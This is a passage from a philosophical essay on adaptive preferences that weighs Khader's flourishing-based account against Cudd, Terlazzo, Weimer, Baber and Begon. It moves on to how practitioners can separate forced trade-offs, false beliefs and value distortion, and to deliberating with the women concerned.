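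They define an adaptive preference as one that a person forms unconsciously in light of the options she thinks she has. Their example from fiction is Charlotte Lucas in *Pride and Prejudice*, who marries the awful Mr Collins for financial security. But Charlotte knows exactly what she is doing. She deliberates better than most people in the novel, so if something is wrong with her situation, it isn't her ability to deliberate.

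This supports Khader's claim that the problem isn't a lack of autonomy, although it doesn't show that her standard of basic flourishing would work better in a clinic. Pennings and Symons call preferences "inappropriately adaptive" when they are based on social injustice and may perpetuate it, which isn't quite Khader's definition. The cosmetic patient's preference might fit their definition even if the patient is well above Khader's minimum level of flourishing. Pennings and Symons don't offer a replacement test, but they suggest that autonomy should never completely override the other principles of medical ethics and that clinicians should be cautious about satisfying such preferences.

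Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, proposes that clinicians begin by asking how a patient's preference came to make sense in her circumstances, whether she has realistic alternatives, and what would have to change if she doesn't, instead of starting with the status of the preference. This is good advice and close in spirit to Khader's. But a doctor must still decide what to do when a patient refuses a ventilator tonight, and Heidarifar accepts that the questions don't yield a single answer.

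### Discounting what people say

Khader's last reason for avoiding the diagnosis is that it can lead others to override or distrust the people diagnosed. We usually defer to someone's decisions about her own life because we think the decisions are hers. A practitioner who concludes that they aren't loses the main reason to defer. Khader adds that people who believe the oppressed are less self-directed than others will be more suspicious of what they say, and so will more easily miss harms that only those affected can see. She borrows an example from the philosopher Uma Narayan, in which women veil partly because they live on income from a shrine, which depends on their visible purity. An official who dismissed their wish to keep the shrine as mere conditioning could take away their living.

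Khader has some evidence that people draw the inference she fears. She quotes a collection on autonomy whose editors report that some readers of relational theories infer that women's choices "are not to be respected" when limited opportunities shaped them. This evidence doesn't show how common the inference is, or whether the theories cause the disrespect rather than just giving prejudiced people something respectable to cite.

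The inference isn't necessary either. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch criticises John Stuart Mill for missing the complexities in women's consent to polygamous marriages, but says that whether the state should intervene is a very tricky question. Khader's own diagnosis could also have similar effects, since an official who hears that a woman's preference conflicts with basic flourishing may stop listening to her just as quickly as one who hears that she isn't autonomous. Her diagnosis probably does less damage, because it concerns a particular preference and doesn't question the woman's judgement about everything else. But this is an untested guess about how officials behave.

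### Cudd's objection

Cudd objects that Khader argues from claims about what it would be legitimate, effective or good to recommend to a claim about what adaptive preferences are. In Cudd's version, the argument is that it would be wrong to tell people to abandon their culture, so their preferences can't be non-autonomous. Cudd admits that this simplifies the argument, but thinks it captures the basic structure. If it does, the argument is bad, just as it would be bad to argue that a patient doesn't have dementia because his family would stop listening to him if they thought he did.

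The objection doesn't affect the argument from misclassification, which doesn't depend on what it would be kind or useful to say. If the mother who eats last has reflected carefully and her preference is still inappropriately adaptive, then such preferences don't all involve a failure to reflect.

It does affect the arguments about practice and testimony. Khader's 2020 article contains a possible reply, where she answers an objection from Oshana. "Autonomy" is a philosopher's term of art with several reasonable, competing conceptions. Khader argues that we therefore have some discretion over which one to adopt, and that we may properly consider what will happen if we adopt it. She compares this with John Rawls's requirement that a conception of justice should be public and able to guide a society in reforming its institutions.

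Whether the reply works depends on how far we can choose what counts as autonomy. We can't choose what counts as dementia, but a poverty line is partly a choice, because no fact about money determines that poverty starts at one income and not at a slightly higher one. A government may therefore reasonably consider who would lose benefits if it drew the line lower. Autonomy seems to involve both fact and choice. There are facts about whether a woman can weigh reasons, whether her husband lies to her about the law, and whether she would dare to refuse him. Philosophers have some choice about which of these facts to group under the word "autonomy" and how to use the resulting concept.

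I think Cudd is right that Khader's practical premises can't show that any particular woman governs herself well. But they can support a conclusion about which concept practitioners should use to identify the preferences that call for a conversation, and her definition requires only that. Khader would need evidence about people with inappropriately adaptive preferences to claim also that they are usually autonomous.

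Cudd also argues that if a lack of autonomy isn't the problem, people with adaptive preferences have no autonomy skills to improve and can't improve conditions in their own community, so they must need outside help. This doesn't seem to follow, because a woman who reasons well but lacks money and allies can look for allies, as the members of the union in Ahmedabad did.

### Terlazzo on being an authority about one's own good

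A more principled objection is related to the worry that Khader's diagnosis could also make officials stop listening. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that states owe people two kinds of respect. Primary recognition respect means giving proper weight to a person's ability to live by her own convictions, and it rules out forcing her to live by someone else's. Secondary recognition respect means treating her as an authority on her own good and taking her view of it seriously, at least about her own life.

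A perfectionist government can show primary respect by offering people opportunities and leaving them free to refuse. Terlazzo thinks it still fails to show secondary respect to those who disagree with it. Her example is a woman who finds uncut female genitals ugly and wants to have hers cut. Even if nobody stops her, a perfectionist state tells her that her considered conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing. Terlazzo illustrates this by contrasting two American documents. The Constitution gives each state two senators, which is just a rule that lets people who disagree live together. The Declaration of Independence says it is self-evident that all men are created equal, which implies that anyone who denies it has false moral beliefs.

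An ordinary person can think that her neighbour is wrong about the good life without disrespecting her in this way. Terlazzo holds the state to a higher standard because states have no freedom of conscience and have obligations to all their citizens. This makes it less clear how the objection applies to Khader, whose practitioners may work for a ministry, a charity or a hospital. A charity worker has freedom of conscience, but a woman who needs the charity's money may see her much as she would see the state.

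Part of Terlazzo's case applies only to Nussbaum. On her reconstruction of Nussbaum's account, a deprived woman's adaptive preference remains adaptive unless she changes it, however long she reflects and however much her life improves. Yet a woman from a privileged background might hold the same preference and count as an authority about it. Terlazzo says this would add insult to injury. Khader avoids the problem because her revision condition exempts a preference that a person would keep in better conditions. Terlazzo still thinks that Khader's appeal to perfectionism undermines an otherwise excellent account, because it implies that such a person is wrong about her own good.

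The objection is serious for contested goods on Nussbaum's list, such as sexual satisfaction or a connection with nature, but much less serious for the small minimum that Khader has in mind. Terlazzo allows that secondary respect may be an obligation that other obligations can outweigh, and a health ministry that says malnutrition is bad for people doesn't seem to wrong the few who sincerely disagree. Genital cutting is the harder case for Khader, because it is one of her own examples and people disagree about it even after careful thought.

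### Terlazzo's alternative

Terlazzo's own account starts from autonomy and requires the options, rather than the choice, to be valuable. In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo argues that a preference is autonomous, and therefore not adaptive, only if the person who developed it was exposed to alternatives that were both valuable and live, meaning that she could realistically take them up. The later version of the account also requires the preference to have survived reflection in light of the better alternatives. Terlazzo calls this an "indirect substantive" account. It places no limit on what the person ends up preferring, so any preference could be autonomous, including one for submission.

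On this account, practitioners can still use a list like Nussbaum's to identify what is likely to stop people forming thoughtful preferences, such as hunger or illiteracy. Using it this way doesn't imply that a person who ends up caring little about an item on the list has made a mistake.

Terlazzo's account requires a practitioner to find out what actually happened to the woman, including which alternatives she had and whether she thought about them, while Khader's requires finding out what would happen to her preference if conditions improved. The first is easier, since a practitioner can see whether there was a school. But Terlazzo's account also covers preferences that do no harm. A boy in an isolated fishing village who never had any other prospects may love fishing and live well by it. His preference isn't autonomous on this account, so it counts as adaptive, although a development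 agency has no obvious reason to worry about it.

### Weimer's mixed theories

The philosopher Steven Weimer argues that Terlazzo's account needs a condition about flourishing to be politically useful, and that Khader's already relies implicitly on autonomy.

Khader's revision condition creates a problem for her because it makes an exception for people like the woman who keeps up her religious fasting in good conditions. Exempting her preference because it is "really" hers sounds like an appeal to autonomy. Weimer considers whether Khader could say instead that choosing one's preferences is itself part of flourishing. He replies that this wouldn't be enough, since a person could choose freely and still fall below the minimum in other ways. The exception makes sense only if people have a claim to decide such things for themselves, which is a claim about autonomy.

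Khader could answer that the exception is practical, since there is no point in trying to persuade a woman who would keep her preference whatever happened. But that doesn't explain why a practitioner shouldn't use force instead. Khader's other reasons against force mostly concern what outsiders fail to understand. After years of discussion with people who know the fasting woman well, there may be little left to misunderstand. I think Weimer is right that only autonomy can then explain why force would be wrong.

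He proposes two theories that use both ideas openly:

- On the first mixed theory, a preference is adaptive if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no recognised, live and valuable alternatives to it.
- On the second, a preference is adaptive if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no recognised, live alternatives to it, valuable or not.

"Recognised" means that the person was aware of the alternative as one she could consider. Weimer also requires that she could deliberate about whether to have the preference at all, since even a brainwashed person can think hard about how to satisfy a preference she already has. This deliberation needn't be conscious. She might look over her options and find herself drifting towards one.

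His example is a clinically depressed man who prefers not to seek help. Suppose that the man lives in a poor mining town with no decent clinic, where people take low spirits for weakness. The alternatives he knows about might be a healer who beats his patients and a pedlar whose pills do nothing. Filling in the case in different ways separates the theories:

| The man's situation | Khader | First mixed theory | Second mixed theory |
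| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He has never thought of getting help, but would accept good treatment | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |
| He has seriously considered the healer and the pedlar, and would accept good treatment | Adaptive | Adaptive | Not adaptive |
| He has never thought of getting help, and would refuse even good treatment | Not adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |

The second mixed theory exempts the man who has thought about the healer and the pedlar, because he considered those options worth thinking about, even though everyone else considers them worthless. Weimer regards this as an advantage, because on the first theory somebody has to decide whether a man's options were valuable before treating his preference as his own, and the man may disagree. Weimer concludes that the first theory is more useful politically, but he chooses the second because it shows more respect for people's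 agency, and he thinks respect should come first.

That seems to me a serious drawback. Very deprived people often have several real options, all of them bad. Jayamma considered domestic service and refused it for political reasons, so on the second theory her preference for the kiln might well be beyond scrutiny. Weimer could reply that an agency can still offer her a better job without scrutinising her preference, which is true and important. But if she turned the job down because moulding is men's work, the theory would discourage the agency from asking her about it, even though she had only ever been able to compare the kiln with worse options.

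The man who would refuse even good treatment raises a problem for Khader, because his refusal may be a symptom of his depression. If good conditions include not being depressed, nobody can say what he would want in them until he has had the treatment he is refusing. The mixed theories have a similar problem. A man without hope may know that a good clinic exists but be unable to take it seriously. Weimer doesn't settle exactly what makes an alternative live, so it is unclear whether the clinic would count as one.

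The first mixed theory and Khader's will agree in most cases, as Weimer himself expects. They differ on why a practitioner should respect a preference that persists in better conditions, and the mixed theory explains this better.

### Thin relational autonomy

Khader has since given autonomy a larger role. In *Beyond Autonomy Fetishism* (2016), she argues that women's empowerment requires thin relational autonomy, the ability to formulate and scrutinise one's own values. She thinks women need it to campaign against oppressive structures and to improve their lives in ways they endorse. It is thin because it doesn't dictate which values women should hold, and it allows that relationships can be empowering. She adds that empowerment also requires other goods and changes in the world around women.

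This doesn't commit Khader to the diagnosis she rejected. The mother who eats last may be very good at scrutinising her values and still have too little food and no money of her own. Empowerment requires several things, so a practitioner can't infer from a woman's lack of power that she lacks autonomy.

But it does make Weimer's criticism harder to resist. The 2011 definition depends on whether people might change a preference after "normative scrutiny", and thin relational autonomy lets people scrutinise their values. A deep preference probably has much of its authority because the person could have scrutinised it and given it up. Khader also wants autonomy to keep limiting paternalism, as long as its definition doesn't make oppressed people deficient from the start.

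Khader's most defensible position is therefore that a lack of autonomy is not what makes a preference inappropriately adaptive, but that autonomy is part of the reason for leaving some harmful preferences alone. A health worker could then raise the subject of food with the mother without having any opinion about the mother's autonomy. If the mother listened and still said no, the health worker would need to credit her with some autonomy.

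## Telling adaptive preferences from hard choices, false beliefs and cultural difference

A mother may eat last because there isn't enough food to go round, because she thinks women need very little, or because she believes that going without is part of being good. A visitor at dinner would see the same thing in each case, but a health worker needs to know the reason to decide what to talk to her about. A lesson on nutrition could help a woman who thinks she needs very little, but it would insult one who knows she is underfed.

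### Three mistakes

Khader's 2011 book describes three mistakes that lead practitioners to find inappropriately adaptive preferences where there are none. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cudd calls them very illuminating but rejects Khader's account of what adaptive preferences are.

One mistake is "psychologizing the structural", or treating an obstacle in a person's circumstances as if it were in her mind. The practitioner assumes that a woman wants what she chose, when she was making the best of a bad situation. *Erreur de diagnostic* (Lemay 2020) gives an example. Nussbaum had attributed women's low participation in a literacy programme in Bangladesh to their not valuing education enough. The political scientist Brooke Ackerly did research there and found that the women were putting their children's education first for the sake of economic security, so a campaign to convince them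 that education matters would not have helped.

Practitioners can also fail to notice an imposed trade-off. Flourishing has several parts, such as health, income and safety, and a bad situation can make a person give up some of one to keep another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband because refusing would anger him, and she could lose her income and physical security. A practitioner who misses this might conclude that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself.

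Cudd finds this an odd example. She thinks the woman is choosing the lesser of two immediate evils, since starvation or assault could kill her sooner than HIV would. Cudd and Khader agree that the decision is rational, so their disagreement matters little here. But Cudd's explanation involves only one good, staying alive. If the woman took the same risk because she would lose her children in a divorce, a longer life wouldn't make up for that loss, and a practitioner would need Khader's point about separate goods to understand her choice.

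The remaining mistake is confusing difference with deprivation, or failing to see that an unfamiliar way of life may be a good one. For example, a visitor might pity a widow for sleeping in a crowded room with her grandchildren, even though she feels sorry for old people who sleep alone.

This last mistake is the hardest to correct by asking questions. If a woman explains that her husband hits her when she refuses him, the practitioner learns about an obstacle she had missed. But a practitioner who is already sure that a crowded room is a deprivation will hear the widow's praise of it as proof of how far the widow has adapted.

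### Khader's four types

In 2013 Khader divided adaptive preferences into four types, which Lemay summarises. "Value distortion" here means that oppression has affected what a person thinks is worth wanting or thinks she deserves.

- In near-complete value distortion, a person has thoroughly absorbed an oppressive view of herself. Lemay's example is a woman who eats less than her husband because she doesn't consider herself worthy of the food.
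- In selective value distortion, she goes along with some oppressive norms but keeps her critical judgement.
- In a forced trade-off, she gives up a basic good in one area of life because no available option secures all of them.
- In factual misperception, she doesn't know that what she is doing harms her.

Khader thinks near-complete distortion may be rare, though it is what people usually have in mind when they talk about adaptive preferences. If she is right, practitioners who assume it are usually wrong. Lemay notes that the economist Bina Agarwal challenged even the standard example, Sen's case of a woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband.

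### One hungry woman, four explanations

Khader's case of a woman who undernourishes herself to feed her husband could belong to any of these types, depending on why she does it.

She may have no better option, because her husband's wages feed the family and nobody eats if he is too weak to work. Begon, drawing on Khader, makes a similar point about mothers who go hungry for their children. They may care more about their children than about themselves, or they may expect well-fed children to look after them later.

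She may instead have a false belief about how much food women need. She thinks housework takes little energy and that her dizziness comes from the heat.

Or she may want people to see her as a good wife. Her sisters-in-law notice and talk about who eats first. She may privately think the custom is silly and still want their good opinion, which could also help her get a loan in a bad month.

Finally, self-sacrifice may be one of her core values. In that case, she would eat last even if nobody were watching, and she would be ashamed of herself if she didn't.

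A related division separates adaptive choices, beliefs, desires and values. Each version of the story illustrates one of these, and the table adds a question that would help to tell that version from the others.

| Why she eats too little | What has adapted | Question that separates it | Closest type | Response that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has no better option | Her choice | Would she eat more if there were enough food and nobody punished her for eating it? | Forced trade-off | Improve her options and leave her values alone |
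| She misjudges how much food women need | Her belief | Would she eat more if she knew what hunger was doing to her? | Factual misperception | Information from somebody she trusts |
| She wants to be seen as a good wife | Her desire | Would she eat more if nobody thought less of her for it? | Selective value distortion | Discussion that includes her family and neighbours |
| She holds self-sacrifice as a core value | Her value | Would she still go without if she had food, knew the risks and had nobody to impress? | Selective or near-complete value distortion | Patient discussion of what the value asks of her |

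The match with Khader's types isn't exact. A core value can be very important to a woman without affecting everything she does. She might never take the first helping at dinner but still fight her brothers in court for a share of their father's land. Her values would then be selectively distorted at most. And if she can only count on help after a bad harvest when her sisters-in-law think well of her, wanting their good opinion may be just another forced trade-off.

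The explanations can also support one another. Hunger is easier to bear for someone who thinks that women need little food, and a woman who has gone without for years may come to take pride in it. So the health worker shouldn't expect only one explanation to be right. But she has a reason to start with food and facts, because neither requires the woman to give up anything she cares about. If the woman then eats properly, there is no need to examine her values. If she doesn't, the health worker has some evidence that those values play a part, and should remember that giving up a core value can be painful.

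### Are most cases rational choices?

Baber thinks that most of the women discussed in this literature are choosing the least bad of their options, sometimes with poor information, and have not adapted their preferences. Baber writes that adaptive preference does happen but is "not nearly as common" as critics of preference utilitarianism imagine.

On Baber's reading, Jayamma would most like a better job, but she has seen what happens to other women at the kiln and concludes that one isn't available. Given that, she would rather do her present job calmly than while furious about the injustice, so she doesn't waste energy on anger. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thinking highly speculative, because Nussbaum hadn't discussed with the women what they believed their rights were.

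Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband, wanted a home without beatings. She thought her real choice was between a home with occasional beatings and sleeping in the street, and she preferred the home. In fact her own family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left. Baber compares this with giving up the extra pay from summer teaching for free time. Someone who does that chooses a bundle of more free time and less money, and she can still dislike having less money.

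This account is convincing for Vasanti and plausible for Jayamma. It is harder to apply to people who say their treatment is right. Baber cites a report that in nineteen countries at least a third of women agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. In Rwanda the figure was 96 percent. Baber suggests that many of these women were describing the local rules rather than giving a moral opinion, since someone who has known only one code may not separate the two. Baber notes in support that acceptance can fall quickly. In Nigeria it fell from 44 to 21 percent of women between 2003 and 2013, and in Benin from 39 to 10 percent over about the same period. Research from 2004 found that secondary or higher education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating.

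Baber concludes from these results that information about other ways of life made the difference, which goes beyond the evidence. Schooling also gives a girl friends, confidence and better marriage prospects, and the surveys don't separate the effects of these from the effect of information. In many of the countries studied, women who worked for pay were at least as likely to justify wife-beating as women who didn't, which fits poorly with the idea that women accept violence only because they depend on their husbands. Poverty may explain some of this, as the poorest women often have to work, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a wage changes what a woman thinks she deserves.

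Baber's example of a real change of preference is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which hostages grew attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that your values change in such a situation. The hostages weren't eager to escape when they had the chance, whereas Nussbaum's women took better options once they believed those options were real. Baber concludes that the women had wanted them all along.

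Khader would read the same behaviour the other way, because under her revision condition a woman who quickly takes a better option may be a typical case of inappropriate adaptation. Offering her something better therefore can't settle the dispute. Knowing what she thought beforehand would help more. If she had always disliked her situation, Baber's description is right. If she had thought it was proper, part of her outlook had adapted, however quickly she then changed her mind.

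Some women also don't take the better option. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still prefer a subordinate position after getting small loans that were supposed to empower them. It argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor Baber's explains an important group of these women, and proposes that people's need for recognition from others does. The woman who wants to be seen as a good wife has that need. Baber could say that she is choosing rationally, partly to gain esteem. That may well be true, but it leaves open why her neighbours esteem wives who go hungry, and whether she agrees with them.

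Baber's claim about how common adaptation is rests mostly on rereading cases that Nussbaum chose for another purpose, and nobody in this dispute has counted how often it occurs. Still, Baber's reading gives practitioners a good starting assumption, that a woman is trapped rather than deluded. If they mistake a trapped woman for a deluded one, they end up lecturing her about something she already knows.

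### Should a forced trade-off count as adaptive?

Khader warns practitioners not to miss forced trade-offs, but she also counts them among adaptive preferences. She can do both because the mistake she warns against is blaming the woman's values, and she thinks a reasonable preference can still warrant public action. When a choice is both rational and the result of an inappropriately adaptive preference, Khader wants practitioners to change only the conditions.

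Cudd asks why anyone would then call the preference adaptive, since there is nothing wrong with it and "a choice made under bad conditions" would describe the situation better. She thinks Khader doesn't distinguish carefully enough between choices and preferences.

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* agrees with Cudd. It describes a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows this harms the girl and doesn't approve of it, but she can't feed her, and a husband with a steady income can. The thesis argues that such cases need different interventions from other adaptive preferences. It also argues that counting them as adaptive preferences risks testimonial injustice, which is giving a person's word too little credit because of who she is. For example, an official who classes the mother's decision as an adaptive preference may not believe her when she says she can't feed her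 daughter.

The example is slightly awkward because the preference is the mother's but the worst of the harm falls on the daughter. Another drawback is that the thesis's proposed definition may exclude the woman who holds self-sacrifice as a core value. It limits adaptive preferences to psychological traits that cause irrational or uninformed decisions, and she may be neither irrational nor uninformed.

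Whether Khader's definition covers forced trade-offs depends on which wording one uses. The revision condition that Cudd quotes includes normative scrutiny as well as better conditions, but a preference that comes from a forced trade-off can change without scrutiny, since the hungry wife will eat as soon as there is enough food. Forced trade-offs easily meet a different third condition that Lemay quotes from the same book, which is that we don't think the person would have formed the preference in good conditions.

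Cudd has the better argument about the name. Using one label for both a woman who has no food and a woman who thinks she doesn't deserve any makes it easy for practitioners to confuse them, which is what Khader wants to prevent. The best reason for keeping the wide label is that an agency looking for adaptive preferences would otherwise miss people who are just as badly off. But the agency can avoid that by looking for deprivation first and asking about preferences afterwards.

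### What lay people think

Philosophers disagree about whether a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy. Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, asked lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that her attitudes were adaptive, and they also tended to regard them as rational, free and a reflection of her identity. These judgments are closer to Khader's and Baber's views than to the view that such women are defective choosers.

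The respondents showed some tendency to blame the woman as well. Their gender and political orientation affected their attitudes, but changing the cultural setting of the story made no difference.

These answers show how people apply words like "free" to a written case, not how women in violent marriages think. Khader hopes that seeing deprived people as reasonable agents will lead others to respect them, but someone who sees a woman's decision to stay as free may also find it easier to blame her for what happens next. The survey doesn't establish that one judgement causes the other, but a practitioner who stresses a woman's agency should probably also mention her options.

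The cultural setting had no effect, which is mildly encouraging because critics of this literature accuse Western writers of judging foreign women by a different standard. But it is weak evidence about aid workers, who have projects to justify and base their judgments on more than a paragraph of text.

### The charge of cultural imperialism

Lemay uses "imperialism" to mean talk that aims to save non-Western women from their traditions and tends to strengthen Western cultural dominance. This is a natural charge to make against the literature on adaptive preferences, in which academics in rich countries often write about poor women elsewhere.

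Uma Narayan argues that Western feminists exaggerate the constraints on women in other cultures and underrate their choices, and do the reverse at home. To check herself for this bias, a practitioner can consider one of Lemay's examples of adaptive preferences, a Western woman who risks her health in cosmetic surgery to meet a standard of beauty. If the practitioner thinks this woman chooses freely but a village woman's domestic choices are conditioned, she should be able to explain the difference. Lemay counts Alison Jaggar among the critics who think that Nussbaum drew up her list of capabilities by an opaque and undemocratic process, without properly including the marginalised women she had consulted.

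Khader can accept both criticisms, which concern how outsiders reach their judgements. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood goes further. She studied women in Cairo's mosque movement, who took up religious roles and spaces traditionally reserved for men while cultivating virtues associated with submission to male authority. They believed that repeated bodily acts train a person's desires and intellect, so they practised a virtue first and expected its meaning to follow. Mahmood argues that feminists who look for agency only in resistance can't understand these women, because people also exercise agency in how they live within a norm. Lemay reads her as holding that condemning an apparently sexist practice in another culture means claiming moral superiority, and that a consistent opponent of imperialism would suspend such judgements. Lila Abu-Lughod similarly attacks the assumption that all women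 want freedom from traditional norms, and considers the project of "saving" Muslim women, which Western countries promoted after the September 11 attacks, ethnocentric and arrogant.

According to Cudd, Khader replies that a vague and minimal idea of flourishing doesn't belong to any one culture, and that people can find common ground by deliberating respectfully. Her definition also depends on how a preference affects a person, so a preference isn't suspect just because it is traditional or religious. Prayer and modesty need not push the Cairo women below a basic minimum, but a wife's submission could if her husband used it to keep her from a doctor. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power*, Khader (2017) offers an explicitly antirelativist way of recognising other women's agency, in response to the worry that doing so would mean keeping quiet about their oppression.

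This is a good answer on hunger and violence. Women in the same village often disagree about who should eat first, and an outsider who suspends all judgement has nothing to offer those who are already complaining. It answers worries about who applies the standard less well. Lemay observes that because Khader leaves the content of flourishing to future deliberation, her account escapes the criticisms that Nussbaum's published list attracted but gives less guidance. The philosopher Soumaya Mestiri asks how anyone who starts by assuming that oppression exists can then judge whether it does.

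Lemay keeps the concept of adaptive preference but refuses to define it by a cross-cultural idea of the good. She would rely instead on more thorough deliberation, because practitioners tend to get more credibility than they deserve and the people they call vulnerable tend to get less than they deserve. The advice is sound, but it is hard to do without a cross-cultural idea of the good. She needs some standard to explain why eating too little is a problem and praying a lot isn't, and her own provisional definition refers to "an objective idea of well-being".

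### Disabled people's testimony

People can also mistake difference for deprivation within their own culture. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon notes growing evidence that disabled people report levels of welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. Someone who is sure that disability is a misfortune can explain these reports away as adaptation, and then nothing a disabled person says in favour of her life will count as evidence.

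The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that if a good life requires the use of one's senses, as it does in Nussbaum's approach, theorists will ignore the preference of a deaf woman who is happy not to hear, because they will see it as a preference for something worse. Begon argues that the approach is also circular. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is supposed to reflect what people with reliable preferences agree on, but a person's preferences seem to count as reliable only if she already values what is on the list.

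Begon proposes asking whether a person has had an opportunity, not whether she values it. Suppose a deaf man who has never had access to meaningful work says that work isn't important for a decent life. That may be a sensible attitude for him, but it isn't good evidence about what people are owed. If he said the same after being offered good jobs, his opinion should count.

Begon argues that the deaf woman has not missed the opportunity to use her senses, because using them doesn't mean using all five. Begon cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and described a world built from touch. What disables many deaf people is how other people treat them, for example when schools concentrate on teaching them to lip-read and speak at the expense of sign language and the rest of their education. In Begon's view, chronic pain and severe paralysis are different because they take away central opportunities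 whatever society does. Begon thinks few people with these conditions would call freedom from pain inessential, and that if some did, their view should not decide what everyone else is entitled to.

Khader's definition could also wrongly bring a contented deaf woman under suspicion. Many deaf people grew up with bad schools and prejudice, so their preferences easily meet the formation condition. Only the flourishing condition can then rule out suspicion, and it does so only if the people who define "health" don't assume that it includes hearing, as they probably will if none of them is deaf.

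Begon's test also applies unevenly. It discounts the views of people who reject an opportunity they have never had, but hearing people who think deafness must be terrible have never been deaf either. People who have lived both ways, such as those who lost their hearing as adults, could help to correct both sides. But they will have adapted somewhat too, and may answer very differently in the first year after the loss than in the tenth.

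## Deliberating with the people concerned

A health worker who wants to know why a woman eats last has to ask her. Khader builds her approach around such conversations, in which a practitioner and the people concerned work together to make a vague standard of flourishing specific.

### How the procedure works

Suppose again that a development worker could train Jayamma as a brick moulder, but Jayamma says that moulding is men's work.

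The worker first flags Jayamma's preference as suspect, because carrying bricks is heavier and worse paid than moulding them, and she formed her view at a kiln that had never let a woman mould.

She then asks Jayamma for her reasons, and the discussion that follows depends on the answer. Jayamma might say that the moulders would drive out any woman who tried, that her husband would take the extra money, or that a woman who does men's work shames her family.

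Next, they discuss the obstacles and trade-offs. If the owner won't hire women as moulders, the course won't help Jayamma, and the worker should talk to him instead. If the moulding shed is unsuitable for children, she would lose her childcare by taking the better job.

They also have to decide what flourishing requires in this place. The worker may have come with a decent wage in mind, while Jayamma may care more about who will support her when she can no longer lift bricks. Both are reasonable interpretations of "economic security", and the worker has no special authority to choose between them.

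They then choose an aim and the means to it, such as the course, a savings group or a campaign to make the owner hire women.

Either of them may change her mind at any stage. If only Jayamma could turn out to be wrong, the worker would be persuading her rather than deliberating with her. Jayamma may meet women who mould bricks in another district and stop thinking of moulding as men's work. The worker may find that Jayamma's apparent resignation was a shrewd judgement about the owner.

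### Why distorted values don't disqualify anyone

Khader accepts that deprivation sometimes distorts people's values. But according to the description of her 2011 book, this doesn't undermine their claim to help design the interventions that will determine the course of their lives.

One reason to deliberate with people is that usually only some of their preferences are distorted, so Khader advises practitioners to look for signs of resistance and build on them. If a wife hides some of her earnings from her husband, the practitioner can ask what she is saving for. Her answer may include a better argument for change than any the practitioner could have offered.

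The woman also knows things that the practitioner doesn't. In her essay on autonomy, Khader lists several reasons why girls leave school early, including violence in the classroom, a lack of jobs afterwards and a wish to get away from controlling parents. A girl can be right about these circumstances even if she is wrong about how much her education matters. Officials who don't ask may try to raise the girls' aspirations, or may even refuse small loans to girls who have dropped out.

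People don't normally have to prove their values are sound before they get a say in their own affairs. A rich man who measures his worth by his car may still speak at the meeting about widening his road. It would be odd to apply a stricter rule to the poor, who usually have more to lose from a bad decision.

These arguments establish that a woman should take part, but they don't make her right about everything. The people deliberating with her should put a lot of trust in her account of what happens when she asks for more food. If she thinks girls need less food than boys, they should listen to her and then probably argue against that view.

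That argument may be more persuasive if it comes from somebody in her own position. *Cluster-randomised controlled trial of community mobilisation in Mumbai slums to improve care* observes that simply giving people information doesn't seem to change how they care for infants or seek treatment. A nurse who tells a woman to stand up to her mother-in-law is recommending something the nurse has never had to do herself. A neighbour who has done it shows that it can be done, and she can say what difficulties it caused her.

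Neighbours can also spare a woman some of the criticism she would face for changing her habits, which an expert cannot do. If one wife starts eating with her husband, people may call her greedy, but they probably won't if all the wives on the street do it. However, neighbours have often adapted to the same conditions, and some will repeat to others what a woman tells the group. A good discussion may therefore need a few people from elsewhere, and a woman may need somebody she can talk to alone.

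### Objections from freedom

Khader considers four objections based on freedom. Intervening in people's preferences might be paternalistic, coercive or disrespectful, or it might violate the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's rule that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Cudd reports the same reply to all four, that practitioners should decide the aims and means of an intervention with the people it affects. This reply answers some of the objections better than others.

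If Jayamma has helped to choose the aim and agreed to the means, the intervention has her consent, so it isn't paternalistic. Starting a conversation with someone because you think what she wants is bad for her may have a paternalistic motive, but friends often do this, and it leaves her free to say no.

Deliberation involves no threats, but it can still be coercive when the practitioner has money to lend. A woman who needs a loan may take a friendly question about her marriage to be a condition of getting one. The absence of threats therefore answers the charge of coercion only if her loan doesn't depend on her answers and she knows that it doesn't.

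Asking someone for her reasons treats her as a person who has some. This is a good reply to the general charge of disrespect, but it doesn't fully answer Terlazzo, who thinks a perfectionist state fails to treat people as authorities on their own good. The practitioner still starts out suspecting that the woman's conviction is incompatible with a decent life. The suspicion is less insulting if the practitioner is willing to discover that it is wrong, but it is still there.

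The harm principle is the easiest of the four to deal with. Mill wrote that a man's own good is a proper reason to reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, but not to compel him, so deliberation is what he recommended. His principle also doesn't protect preferences that harm other people, such as a parent's preference for having a daughter's genitals cut.

### When they still disagree

Cudd thinks these replies succeed as long as people really do prefer flourishing. But the procedure has no further step if, for example, a health worker talks for a year with someone like the woman who kept up her religious fasting after she had plenty to eat, and that person still says no.

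The health worker may still do quite a lot. She can keep the offer open, since people change their minds later. She can continue with improvements the woman does not object to, such as treating her for worms. The agency she works for can decline to spend its own money on something it considers harmful, because refusing to pay for something is different from preventing it. She can also protect other people, for instance by arranging school meals for the woman's daughters.

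The practitioner may not use force, or make the woman's life harder until she gives in. For someone with few alternatives, withdrawing an unrelated benefit to encourage agreement is a threat, even if it seems mild.

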